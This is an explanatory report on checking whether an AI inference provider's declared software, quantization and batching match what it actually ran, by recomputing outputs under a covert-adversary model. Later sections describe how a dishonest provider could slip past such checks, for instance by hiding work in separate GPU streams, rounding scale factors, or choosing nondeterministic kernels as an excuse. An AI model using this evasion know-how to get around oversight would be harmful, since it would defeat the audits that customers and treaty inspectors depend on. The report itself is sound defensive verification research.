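# Detecting undeclared changes to an AI inference service's software or batching by recomputing its outputs

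## How a model service is declared and why recomputed outputs can differ

Companies that serve large language models run them on graphics processors (GPUs) in data centers and sell access over the internet. Customers see the text they send and receive, but not the hardware or software that processes it. The provider, which runs the service, can declare its configuration: the model weights and their number format, the software, the chips, and how many requests share each pass through the model. A verifier can test this declaration by rerunning a recorded request under the declared configuration and comparing the new output with the original. This recomputation, called replay, can reveal undeclared changes to software or batching because GPUs round nearly every number they compute, and the rounding depends on how they arrange the arithmetic.

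Most of the direct evidence dates from late 2025 and 2026 and comes from a few groups, so many findings each rest on a single team's experiments.

Suppose a provider declares that it runs Qwen3-8B, a model whose weights anyone can download, with 16-bit weights on NVIDIA A100 chips. It also declares its software stack: the inference engine (the program that schedules requests and runs the model, here the open-source vLLM), the attention code, the numerical libraries and the drivers. Its declared batch size is 16, meaning that sixteen requests go through the model together. If the provider runs twenty together but logs only sixteen, the sixteen logged customers still get answers that read well. Recomputing those answers might show whether the other four requests left any trace in them. The provider could also keep the declared batch size but store the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 without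 declaring it. This is called quantization, and it saves memory and time but loses some accuracy.

### Who would want to check

Customers have a more obvious interest in detecting undeclared changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that advertises one model and serves a smaller or quantized one to cut costs. A provider under heavy load may also reroute requests to a less busy variant, and a software fault can degrade a service unintentionally. In all these cases, a researcher who thought they were measuring the advertised model has wrong results. *IMMACULATE* (2026) adds that some providers charge for reasoning tokens they hide from customers, who cannot tell from the visible output whether the count is inflated.

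The other setting is an agreement, perhaps between rival states, that limits what each side does with large amounts of AI computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that declared uses ran as claimed and confirming that no undeclared uses exist. In this setting, the four unlogged requests matter more than answer quality. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists three things a provider might try under such monitoring: running hidden work as extra batch entries, modifying its inference software without reporting it, or smuggling messages out through its choice of output tokens (a form of steganography).

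Cankaya treats the provider as a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced the notion in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, placing it between two older models, the semi-honest party, which follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious party, which may do anything. Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. For example, if ε is one half, a strategy certain to succeed must be detected with probability at least one half. The definition makes cheating risky but does not prevent it, and the risk needed to deter a party depends on what that party stands to gain.

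That suits the inference problem rather well, since a verifier can rerun only a sample of what a large service does. It also shows why rounding matters. If honest reruns never quite agree, a provider caught with a mismatch can blame numerical noise, and a covert adversary who can count on that excuse has little reason not to cheat.

### One request, from prompt to token

An engine first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prefill phase, the model processes all of them at once and stores intermediate results for each, called keys and values, in a cache. In the decode phase, it produces the answer one token at a time. At each step, it processes the newest token, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and computes logits, one score for each token that could come next. A sampling rule uses these scores to pick the next token, and the step repeats.

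Decoding a single request leaves most of a GPU idle, so engines decode many together. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured 845 tokens per second with ten requests in flight and 931 with eleven. Providers therefore benefit from keeping batches full, and modern engines add and remove requests between passes, as *CoRun* (2026) describes. A request that starts among fifteen others may finish among nine. *Vosti* (2026) points out that an engine may also split a long prompt into chunks, reuse a cached beginning from an earlier request, or predict several tokens ahead and check them together. Each of these variations, including batch size, can change the last bits of the logits, although they should affect only speed.

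Sampling looks like the step that would make recomputation hopeless, since it draws tokens at random. But the randomness comes from a generator that a seed, a single starting number, fully determines. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, build on the method that vLLM and most other modern engines use, the Gumbel-max trick. The engine draws a noise value *g* for each candidate token *i* and picks the token with the highest

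score(*i*) = logit(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting for how adventurous the output should be. Say two tokens have logits 12.0 and 11.7, *T* is 1, and the seed yields noise of 0.2 and 0.9. The scores are 12.2 and 12.6, and the second token wins. A verifier with the same seed draws the same 0.2 and 0.9, and will pick the same token unless its logits differ by enough to close a gap of 0.4. Rounding almost never does that. It matters when two scores nearly tie.

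At temperature zero, the noise term drops out and the sampler always picks the token with the highest logit. *DiFR* notes that a customer can then check a service for an open-weight model without the provider's cooperation. At any other temperature, the provider has to share the seed.

How much the verifier can compare depends on what it receives. Every service returns at least text, and some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the chosen token and perhaps to some alternatives. Cai and colleagues found in a survey that, in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to twenty per position, Together.ai returned only the one for the chosen token, and Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. The verifier could also compare the model's internal values, the 4,096 or more numbers that a large model computes for each token at each layer.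 Sending them all would be impractical, so Karvonen and colleagues have the provider compress them into an activation fingerprint, a handful of numbers that it records for later comparison. Cankaya suggests that one fingerprint, taken at the last layer and the last token of a long sequence, can represent everything computed before it.

Internal values are sensitive to much smaller changes than text is. A token changes only when the logits differ enough to flip a choice, whereas internal values shift at once. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching fingerprints of these values don't prove that the model chose the text. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and submit fingerprints that would match on replay, even though the model would never have chosen those words.

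### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the consequence using decimal numbers with three significant digits, and the hand-worked sum here uses the same format. Let *a* = 1230, *b* = 4 and *c* = 4, with each result rounded to the nearest number that three digits can express.

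- (*a* + *b*) + *c*: 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1234 again, and again 1230.
- *a* + (*b* + *c*): 4 + 4 is 8, exactly. 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

The true answer is 1238. Both orders of addition follow the format's rules, but their results differ in the last digit it keeps. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative.

Models add numbers in binary, and rounding can make the total depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, the 16-bit format in which many models run. BF16 keeps seven binary digits after the leading one, so the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078, and anything between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough for the total to round up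 to 1.0078. Adding either of them to 1.0 first gives 1.0, and adding the other still gives 1.0. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total for this triple, but the paper has another triple (0.1, −0.1 and 0.2) whose total depends on the order even in FP32. More digits make the differences smaller and rarer but don't eliminate them. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

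### What sets the order

Running a language model consists largely of computing long sums. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and the attention and normalization steps also contain long sums. The order in which the machine adds these terms is called the reduction order, and several layers of the system affect it.

The lowest layer is the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices in circuits called tensor cores, and the wiring of these circuits determines how they combine a small group of terms, which software cannot change. On the A100, according to Cankaya, one unit adds eight products to a running total in a single operation, and an instruction chains two such units to cover sixteen terms. Other chip generations are wired differently and also approximate functions such as exponentials and square roots differently, so a change of hardware can alter results even where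 no sum is involved.

The layer above the chip consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU. A kernel for matrix multiplication divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores. If there are too few tiles to keep the cores busy, it may also split the sums into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial results at the end. Engineers call this split-K. In the toy sum, one core adding 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1230, but if one core holds 1230 while another adds the two 4s, the combined result is 1240. Attention kernels divide the cached tokens among cores in a similar way. If there are 1,000 tokens and the work needs to be split four ways, each core might take 250.

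The choice of kernel and the way it divides the work depend on the shapes of the matrices, which depend partly on the batch size. In decode, each request contributes one row to the matrix, so the provider in the running case declares sixteen rows but runs twenty. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the prompt length, so sixteen prompts of 500 tokens make 8,000 rows. The numerical library uses the shape to select the option predicted to be fastest. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the choices made by cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library, and so catalogued them shape by shape. Going from sixteen rows to twenty may therefore change the reduction order or leave it the same, and the only way to tell is to look it up or try it.

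The neighbors' words do not enter the sum. As Gond and colleagues explain, a request's numbers change because its own additions happen in a different order, whatever the other requests contain. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, can be an exception. Karvonen and colleagues note that where those parts have limited capacity, a token's route may depend on what else is in the batch.)

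A new library version can also change the outputs, because it can bring new kernels or new rules for choosing among them. The number of GPUs that share a sum can change them too, since the GPUs have to combine their partial results in some order. *Reproducibility*, a page of vLLM's documentation, states that vLLM does not offer reproducible results by default, and that with the right settings it offers them only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM.

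### Differences that repeat and differences that do not

When the same kernels run on the same shapes on the same kind of chip, the additions happen in the same order and give the same result to the last bit. Thinking Machines tested this with a short program that multiplies the same pair of 2,048-by-2,048 matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and all thousand results were identical in every bit. The test is a counterexample to the popular explanation that a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its threads happen to finish. Thinking Machines quotes and disagrees with a passage by Yuan and colleagues that describes the order of a sum as a matter of thread scheduling.

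A second program multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplies only the first row by that same matrix. Mathematically, the first row of the result does not depend on the other rows. The two versions of that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 terms that can each be as large as a million. The same discrepancy appears each time the program runs, so the results are repeatable at a given batch size but can differ between batch sizes. A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result whatever the batch size. These kernels are usually slower, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents them as an optional feature still in beta.

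An operation called atomic addition does introduce true randomness. Several cores add their partial results to one shared number, and the hardware guarantees that every result is added but not in which order. The order can vary with memory traffic, clock speed and even temperature. A kernel that sums floating-point numbers this way can therefore return different bits when it is run again on the same chip with the same inputs.

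Thinking Machines wrote in 2025 that a typical forward pass (one run of the whole model) contains no atomic additions, and Gond and colleagues agree. This is usually true, but there are exceptions. Cankaya found that Qwen3-8B, quantized with GPTQ, gave different log-probabilities on repeated runs when he switched off vLLM's usual kernel for that format. vLLM had fallen back on an older kernel whose source code contained atomic additions. With the usual kernel switched on, the model's results repeated exactly. LoRA adapters (small add-on weights that customize a model) may be another exception. According to the vLLM documentation, batch-invariant mode computes certain sums for these adapters in a fixed order "instead of with atomics", which implies that the default path uses atomic additions.

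What a verifier can conclude from a mismatch depends on whether the declared stack contains atomic additions. If it does, two honest runs may disagree, so a difference in the last bits is not evidence of an undeclared change. If it doesn't, the only unknown is the load on the server. The customer cannot know how many other people sent requests in the same second, but the provider can. Cankaya's central point is that the provider can record this number as one integer per forward pass, which lets a verifier predict differences that would otherwise look like noise.

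### Keeping the two runs on the same text

Sending a prompt again and comparing the answers is an unreliable check, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

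These forks happen when two tokens have almost the same probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model at the same point in the same text gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. Each run picked the more probable word, so the two runs then continued from different text, and a verifier can learn nothing about the hardware or the batch from the later tokens. To measure how quickly such differences spread, Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with batching, for 512 tokens each. The two runs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first disagreement, most requests reached a second almost immediately.

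Teacher forcing avoids this. At each position, the verifier feeds in the tokens that the provider recorded, computes the logits that should follow, and compares them with the provider's output. It then moves to the next position using the recorded token, even if its own run would have picked a different one. In the Feynman example, a verifier checking one of the eight "New York City" answers would see a near-tie resolved the other way at token 103, but would still go on to check token 104 of the same answer. A long response therefore provides hundreds of separate comparisons, each on the same input that the provider's model received.

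Because the whole text is known in advance, the verifier can check it more efficiently by processing the prompt and answer together in a single prefill pass instead of decoding step by step. Karvonen and colleagues do this and put the throughput gain at three to five times. Gond and colleagues rate prefill as one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than decode. But using prefill changes the matrix shapes and therefore the reduction order, so a verifier who wants the provider's exact bits has to feed the recorded tokens through decode one at a time, at the recorded batch sizes.

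### Exact match or tolerance

A bit-exact match asks whether every bit agrees. The answer is yes or no, with no threshold to argue over, and a cryptographic hash of the internal values is enough to compare. In exchange the verifier must know nearly everything about the original run. Cankaya's list covers:

- the exact model of the chip
- the weights, in the number format that the provider actually deployed
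- how the provider divided the model among GPUs, for prefill and decode separately
- the versions of all the software, and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every forward pass, and, if the engine mixes prefill and decode in one pass, which entries were which and how long each was.

The verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed to reproduce the choice of tokens. The stack must not use floating-point atomic additions.

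A tolerance test checks whether the difference is larger than honest operation would produce. Karvonen and colleagues frame it as a choice between two hypotheses: the provider followed its declaration and all discrepancies are benign, or it departed from the declaration somewhere. The verifier still needs the weights, the sampling settings and a trusted implementation of its own. It doesn't need the batch sizes or the provider's exact stack, but it does need a collection of runs known to be honest, on whatever range of chips and software it is willing to accept, to show how much honest results differ. It averages the differences over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from those runs. The evidence must show how large a difference is, as log-probabilities or an activation fingerprint do. A hash can't, because changing a single bit of the hashed data changes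 the hash completely.

Karvonen and colleagues expected exact comparison to remain limited to controlled settings with batch-invariant kernels on fixed hardware, because real deployments vary so much. Half a year later, Cankaya argued that ordinary kernels are enough if the provider keeps the right records. They disagree more about how much a provider will disclose than about arithmetic. A customer of a commercial service can expect far less disclosure than an inspector under a treaty.

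The choice also affects which changes a verifier can detect. Cankaya ranks number format and quantization among the largest sources of numerical difference and batch size among the smallest. Weights secretly cut to 4 bits should therefore be easy to detect under either method. The four unlogged requests are harder to detect because they shift the results about as much as a busy evening would, and a threshold set on ordinary traffic already allows for shifts of that size.

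## Replay on identical hardware: which software changes alter the outputs

An exact comparison is useful only if honest runs match bit for bit. Cankaya tested whether they do on NVIDIA GPUs rented from the cloud services RunPod and Vast.ai. He first described the results in a December 2025 blog post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, and gave the details in the June 2026 paper.

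He ran vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers (another open-source program for running models) in their default configurations, without the settings that force reproducible results. Most prompts were ordinary prose of about 10,000 tokens. He recorded only log-probabilities from vLLM, because its public interface offers no other numerical output. From Transformers he also recorded key vectors and sometimes hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. He used teacher forcing for decode.

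Cankaya compared two runs using the L2 distance between their outputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The distance is zero only if every number matches. If one run gives log-probabilities of −0.70 and −1.20 and another gives −0.70 and −1.24, the distance is 0.04.

### Runs that repeat exactly

At a given batch size, the distance was zero whenever Cankaya fixed the GPU model, the quantization format and its kernel, the number of GPUs sharing each matrix multiplication, and the software stack. The stack includes the versions of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs) and PyTorch (a machine-learning library).

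The tests covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from BF16 down to 4-bit integers. Mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-4.6 also reproduced their outputs exactly, with contexts of about 120,000 tokens and across several GPUs. A few models with integer weights did not reproduce their outputs exactly.

The individual chip made no difference. An A100 at RunPod and an A100 at Vast.ai gave identical results, although they were different versions of the product with different connections to the server. In a larger test, Cankaya ran one prompt through Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU products, and all ten runs on each product gave the same output. Both versions of the A100 also matched each other, and two versions of the H100 matched the newer H200. The A40 did not match the A100, even though NVIDIA sells both under the name Ampere. "Identical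 hardware" therefore means chips whose arithmetic circuits work the same way, which the product name doesn't always show.

### Stacks that do not repeat

The models whose outputs did not repeat exactly had 4-bit integer weights, which a GPU usually converts back to 16 bits as it multiplies, a step called dequantization. One was Qwen3-8B quantized with GPTQ. Its outputs varied only when vLLM used exllama, the older kernel with atomic additions, instead of its usual Marlin kernel. The same model quantized with AWQ repeated exactly. The other was Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose variation Cankaya also traced to 4-bit dequantization. Because the exllama code is public, a verifier can find the atomic additions by reading it before any replay.

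Cankaya identified no other source of true randomness in his experiments, but Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) reported one five months later in *BlockLock*. They ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with a fixed 117-token prompt, alone in its batch, and generated 320 tokens at temperature zero. With PyTorch's default settings, one test program produced two different texts in four runs, and another produced three different texts in three runs. In one comparison, a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step at that magnitude, and a different token was selected.

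A profiler showed that PyTorch had chosen an attention kernel from cuDNN, a closed-source NVIDIA library. When Qi and colleagues disabled both that kernel and TF32, a mode that shortens 32-bit numbers before multiplying them, all runs matched bit for bit. They made only three or four runs of each kind and could not identify which operation inside the kernel was responsible. Still, the finding complicates a test that requires exact matches. Cankaya's H100 runs gave identical outputs each time, so the H100 itself is not the cause. PyTorch offers its attention function under one name, SDPA, but chooses among several kernels to run it, so a provider that declares only "SDPA" hasn't told the verifier which kernel ran.

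Randomness can also enter after the logits are computed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines, with Transformers as the reference. One of them, LMDeploy, breaks exact ties between tokens unpredictably, because several parts of the GPU search for the highest logit in parallel and timing determines which tied token it selects. PyTorch always selects the tied token with the lowest token ID. A verifier comparing logits would therefore find a perfect match even if the selected tokens differed.

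Other differences arise because the engine makes choices at run time that the declared versions don't determine. Some software times several variants of a kernel and keeps the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated such a search on the same GPU and selected a different variant for one of nine matrix shapes, because two variants were almost equally fast. An honest provider that restarts its server could therefore get a different reduction order without changing any software.

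The contents of the cache also affect the outputs. *Vosti* compared complete sets of logits from vLLM's default mode, running Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. When the engine split the same prompt into chunks of different sizes, 49 of 90 pairs matched. When it reused a cached beginning from an earlier request instead of recomputing it, 3 of 14 pairs matched. Cankaya's list of what a provider must record includes the lengths of the entries in a mixed batch, which should help with chunks, but it omits cache reuse, so a provider could record everything on the list and still fail the replay.

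Cache reuse might also explain why vLLM's scores varied between repeats in the engine comparison by Pape and colleagues. They ran one request at a time, at temperature zero, on a single H100, and repeated each test with twelve seeds, which should have had no effect. Most engines got the same score every time on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions. But vLLM, which reuses cached prefixes by default, scored 69.28% plus or minus 2.56 points with Qwen3 Thinking 30B.

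### Changes that alter the bits and changes that do not

Once a stack repeats exactly, testing a software change is simple: make the change and see whether the distance is still zero.

Of the two common ways to divide a model among GPUs, tensor parallelism makes the outputs depend on the number of GPUs and pipeline parallelism does not. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next GPU, so every sum still takes place on one chip, in the same order. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and saw no change. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs split individual matrices and combine their partial results, so going from two GPUs to four regroups the sums and alters the bits.

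Software versions are harder to predict. Between CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, the hidden states and key vectors on an A100 were identical in all 29 layers that Cankaya sampled. The release notes for the matrix library, cuBLAS, listed no new kernels for that chip, so the two versions were probably running the same code. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1 to 5%, measured as the L2 distance divided by the size of the vector. The difference accumulated from layer to layer. Cankaya attributes it to cuBLAS 12.0, which changed the set of available kernels and the rules for choosing among them. (A footnote in the paper gives the newer version as CUDA 12.0 instead of 12.1, but the comparison spans that release either way.)

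Replacing an entire library can leave the outputs unchanged. Cankaya ran one layer of Qwen3-4B with cuBLAS and with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source alternative. At 8,000 tokens, the results were bit-identical on the A100 and the H100. On the L40, 38% of one matrix multiplication's output values differed.

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of changing only the matrix multiplication kernel. Chen ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in vLLM on an RTX 4090, with weights and intermediate values stored as 8-bit integers. A single vLLM setting selects between two kernels for multiplying 8-bit integer matrices, one built with CUTLASS and one with the Triton compiler. With the smaller model, each kernel reproduced its own outputs for eight prompts exactly after a restart. But the two kernels never produced the same text for any of those eight prompts, or for any of the 64 prompts in a larger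 run.

The difference has to come from the last step, in which each kernel multiplies the integer total by scale factors to turn it back into a floating-point number, then rounds the result. A different order of addition, the usual explanation, can't be the cause here because integers add up exactly in any order as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it, and Chen confirmed that it always did. When Chen fed both kernels the same inputs, about five output numbers in a million differed, never by more than one BF16 step, but that was enough to change every text.

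Chen then rounded the weights' scale factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it normally introduces no rounding error. With these scales, the kernels produced identical texts on all eight prompts for the smaller model and all sixteen for the larger one. Rounding the scales therefore made a previously obvious change of kernel undetectable.

### Replaying on a different chip

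A verifier may not own the provider's model of GPU. Replaying on another model alters the bits even if the provider was honest, so a distance above zero no longer means anything by itself. Cankaya measured how far a wrong software setting stands out against this background:

ratio = distance with another GPU and the wrong setting / distance with another GPU and the right setting.

When the ratio is close to 1, the change of GPU hides the wrong setting, but at 10 the wrong setting is easy to see. The last column of the table gives this ratio for tests comparing the A100 with the H100, listing prefill and then decode where both were measured. The table omits batch size because its effect also depends on prompt length and inference phase.

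| Change | Alters the bits on the same hardware | Still visible from different hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization method: AWQ or GPTQ, both 4-bit | Yes | Yes (26.7 and 21.0) |
| Attention code: eager, SDPA or FlashAttention-2 | Yes | Yes (10.5 and 5.0) |
| Tensor parallelism over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | Yes | No (0.90, prefill only) |
| Marlin kernel on or off, same format | Probably (Cankaya held the kernel fixed in the runs that matched) | No (0.99 and 0.95) |
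| 8-bit kernel from CUTLASS or Triton (Chen) | Yes with ordinary scales, no with powers of two | Not tested |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 | Yes (1 to 5% in hidden states) | No ratio reported |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on the A100 | No | No |
| Pipeline parallelism over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | No | No |
| Minor firmware differences | No | No |
| Other work on the same GPU in a separate CUDA stream | No | No |

A CUDA stream, in the last row, is a queue of operations that a GPU can work through alongside other queues.

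In Cankaya's rough ranking by size, quantization has the largest effect, followed by the attention code and then the GPU model. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the choice between prefill and decode rank together at the bottom. He found that differences from separate sources roughly add up. The ranking explains the last column, because a change with a smaller effect than the GPU model is hidden when the GPU model changes too. However, each ratio comes from only one or two combinations of model and software.

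In the running example, a verifier should be able to detect that a provider secretly used 4-bit weights instead of the declared 16-bit ones, even when recomputing the outputs on a different type of chip. The verifier would need the same type of chip as the provider to detect the use of four GPUs per copy of the model instead of the declared two.

The December post explains that the changes in the first two rows remain detectable on different hardware because they are "qualitatively different math". That is right for quantization, because AWQ and GPTQ represent the same original weights with different integers, so the resulting models contain different numbers. It is less clear for attention, because eager, SDPA and FlashAttention-2 all compute the same formula. They divide the work differently and round at different points, and the accumulated effect is apparently larger than that of changing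 the chip.

### How far the differences reach the text

Most of these changes first alter only the last digits of a number. Whether a customer could notice them depends on how often two tokens nearly tie. Cooper and colleagues measured this across 2.6 million positions, using three small models and four sets of math and science problems. At each position, they compared the gap between the two highest logits with how much that gap shifted when they moved from one GPU model to another, because a token can change only if the shift is larger than the gap.

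The models were usually confident, but at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below *x* was roughly ρ × *x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. In BF16, the median shift between GPU models was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, a shift of that size exceeds the gap at about 0.63% of positions. Half of those shifts go in the direction that widens the gap, which leaves a chance *p* of about 0.3% that any given token changes. The chance that an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

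1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*,

which for 500 tokens comes to about 80%. Cooper and colleagues found that between 31% and 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the problem set, got a different text on at least one pair of GPU models. Their own predictions from this formula were typically about one and a half times the measured rate, which is fairly close for a calculation that treats gaps and shifts as independent.

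The formula also implies that higher precision reduces the number of changed tokens, but never to zero. If the shift is ten times smaller, a tenth as many tokens change. With 32-bit arithmetic, the output text differed on fewer than 1% of the problems.

Yuan and colleagues measured how benchmark results varied for four models across 12 configurations, which combined two GPU models (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16 at temperature zero, the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, diverged across configurations on more than 90% of the problems in a math benchmark, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, its BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across configurations, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation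 of about 9,000 tokens. For the two models without long reasoning, these standard deviations were less than 2 points and 100 to 200 tokens.

Scores are still a poor way to detect such changes. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and averaged the results, the standard deviation of those averages across six configurations in BF16 was below 1 point for all four models. Nearly every answer's text may have changed even though the average score barely did.

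The largest differences that Pape and colleagues found between engines came from prompt handling and default sampling settings, and had little to do with rounding. With the same weights, the same H100 and temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of a set of school math problems in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Ollama inserted an extra start-of-text token into the prompt, even with the option meant to pass prompts through unchanged. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalizes repeated tokens by default, which hurts a model that has to restate numbers as it reasons. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

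Numerical effects remained even when the prompts and defaults matched. Turning off cache reuse in Ollama changed the same model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Turning off CUDA graphs, which let an engine launch a recorded sequence of GPU operations in one step, changed GPQA scores by up to three questions. No optimization consistently raised or lowered the scores.

For verification, a declared configuration therefore has to include the exact tokens that enter the model and every later adjustment to the logits, not just a model and engine name such as "Qwen3-8B on vLLM". An undeclared change of engine can also harm customers. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of adversarial prompts against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines.

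### What a mismatch implies

If the declared stack has no source of randomness, a mismatch proves that something about the original run differed from the replay, but it doesn't identify the cause. The cause could be a new library, a different kernel, another GPU model, a cached prompt, an extra request in the batch, or even the date. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, this alone made up to 37.6% of the comparisons between GPUs diverge, and the divergence looked just like a hardware effect.

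A large difference between the original and recomputed outputs suggests different weights or different input, while a small one suggests that the software grouped the terms of a sum differently. But small differences from several sources add up, and a routine library update may look the same as a change the provider wants to hide.

A verifier with the right hardware can also replay the request under other configurations until one matches. This search can quickly require a lot of computation, because three kinds of attention code, three tensor-parallel settings, five library versions and sixteen batch sizes make 720 combinations. But if one of them reproduces thousands of recorded numbers exactly, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that outputs carry enough information for this kind of search.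 It reports that numerical deviations can identify the system behind a known model, even from its text alone.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that flags a service whenever its output distribution changes, and deliberately doesn't try to distinguish a new model from a new CUDA version. A researcher who needs stable results doesn't need to know the cause, because both changes affect their work. The difference matters a great deal to a treaty inspector, since a new model would be a breach, while a new CUDA version may be maintenance.

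A covert adversary might choose a stack with a nondeterministic component, such as the cuDNN kernel, to have an excuse for every mismatch. The verifier can best protect against this by requiring a deterministic stack beforehand and testing it by running the same request several times.

### What a match implies

A match rules out every configuration that would have given different bits, but it doesn't distinguish the declared configuration from others that give the same bits. A provider that runs A100s and declares CUDA 12.8 but uses 12.9 will pass, at least with the models and layers that Cankaya tried. So will one that declares H100s but uses H200s, which matters if an agreement limits the number of advanced chips.

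Checking more requests can narrow the set of software configurations that could have produced the outputs. Two libraries that give the same results on a long prompt may differ on a short one, as cuBLAS and CUTLASS sometimes do, so a verifier should sample requests of different lengths. Hidden states and log-probabilities also narrow the set further than text does. For properties that matter to an agreement, Cankaya suggests requiring the provider to use kernels whose results depend on those properties. This would rule out kernels that give the same bits regardless of those properties, even if they are faster or more convenient.

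Some changes will pass however many requests the verifier samples, because they don't affect the arithmetic. A provider could copy every prompt to a third party, keep logs it promised to delete or miscount the tokens it bills for without changing the logits. Separate work on the same chip can also go undetected. In Cankaya's tests, running other CUDA streams at the same time did not change the results, so the provider in the running example could process its four unlogged requests in a separate stream without changing any bit of the outputs for the sixteen it declared.

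## What outputs reveal about batching

A provider can also run unlogged requests by adding them to the declared batch, which takes less computing time than running them separately. Gond and colleagues found that adding an eleventh request did not slow the other ten. But requests in a batch go through the same matrix multiplications, so an extra one can change the last digits of the others' results.

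### How the batch size gets into a sum

*CoRun* illustrates how the number of rows can change a sum, using a kernel that adds up each row of a matrix on two cores. Suppose one row is 1230, 4, 4, 4, in the three-digit format used earlier. If it is the only row, the kernel gives each core half of it so that neither is idle. The halves come to 1230 and 8, and the total rounds to 1240. If the batch has four rows, each core adds whole rows from left to right, and this row's total is 1230.

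A real engine has many such switches. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) traced several on H100 chips. The attention code FlashAttention-3 splits the cached tokens into a number of pieces that depends on the batch. Mixture-of-experts layers take their kernel settings from the table entry closest to the number of tokens in the batch. When several GPUs combine partial results, the method depends on how many bytes they send for the batch.

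Different settings sometimes give identical bits, and the source code doesn't show when the bits will differ. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Xin and colleagues found that all 18 settings in the mixture-of-experts table gave identical results. But in a model with smaller attention heads, two tile widths of FlashAttention-3 gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities.

### Prefill and decode

Cankaya kept the first request in a batch unchanged, added other requests alongside it, and checked whether the first request's numbers changed. They generally did, but the exceptions followed a different pattern in each of the two phases.

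In prefill, the matrix has as many rows as the batch size times the prompt length. If a kernel uses 128-by-128 tiles and the product has 4,096 columns, a single 100-token prompt gives only 32 tiles. That is too few for the 108 cores of an A100, so the library may split the sums until the batch contains enough other prompts. A single 4,000-token prompt gives 1,024 tiles, which already keep the cores busy, so there is no reason to change the method as more prompts are added. Cankaya's results are consistent with this explanation. As prompts grew longer, the differences disappeared first among the larger batch sizes, and above about 4,000 tokens the batch size made no difference.

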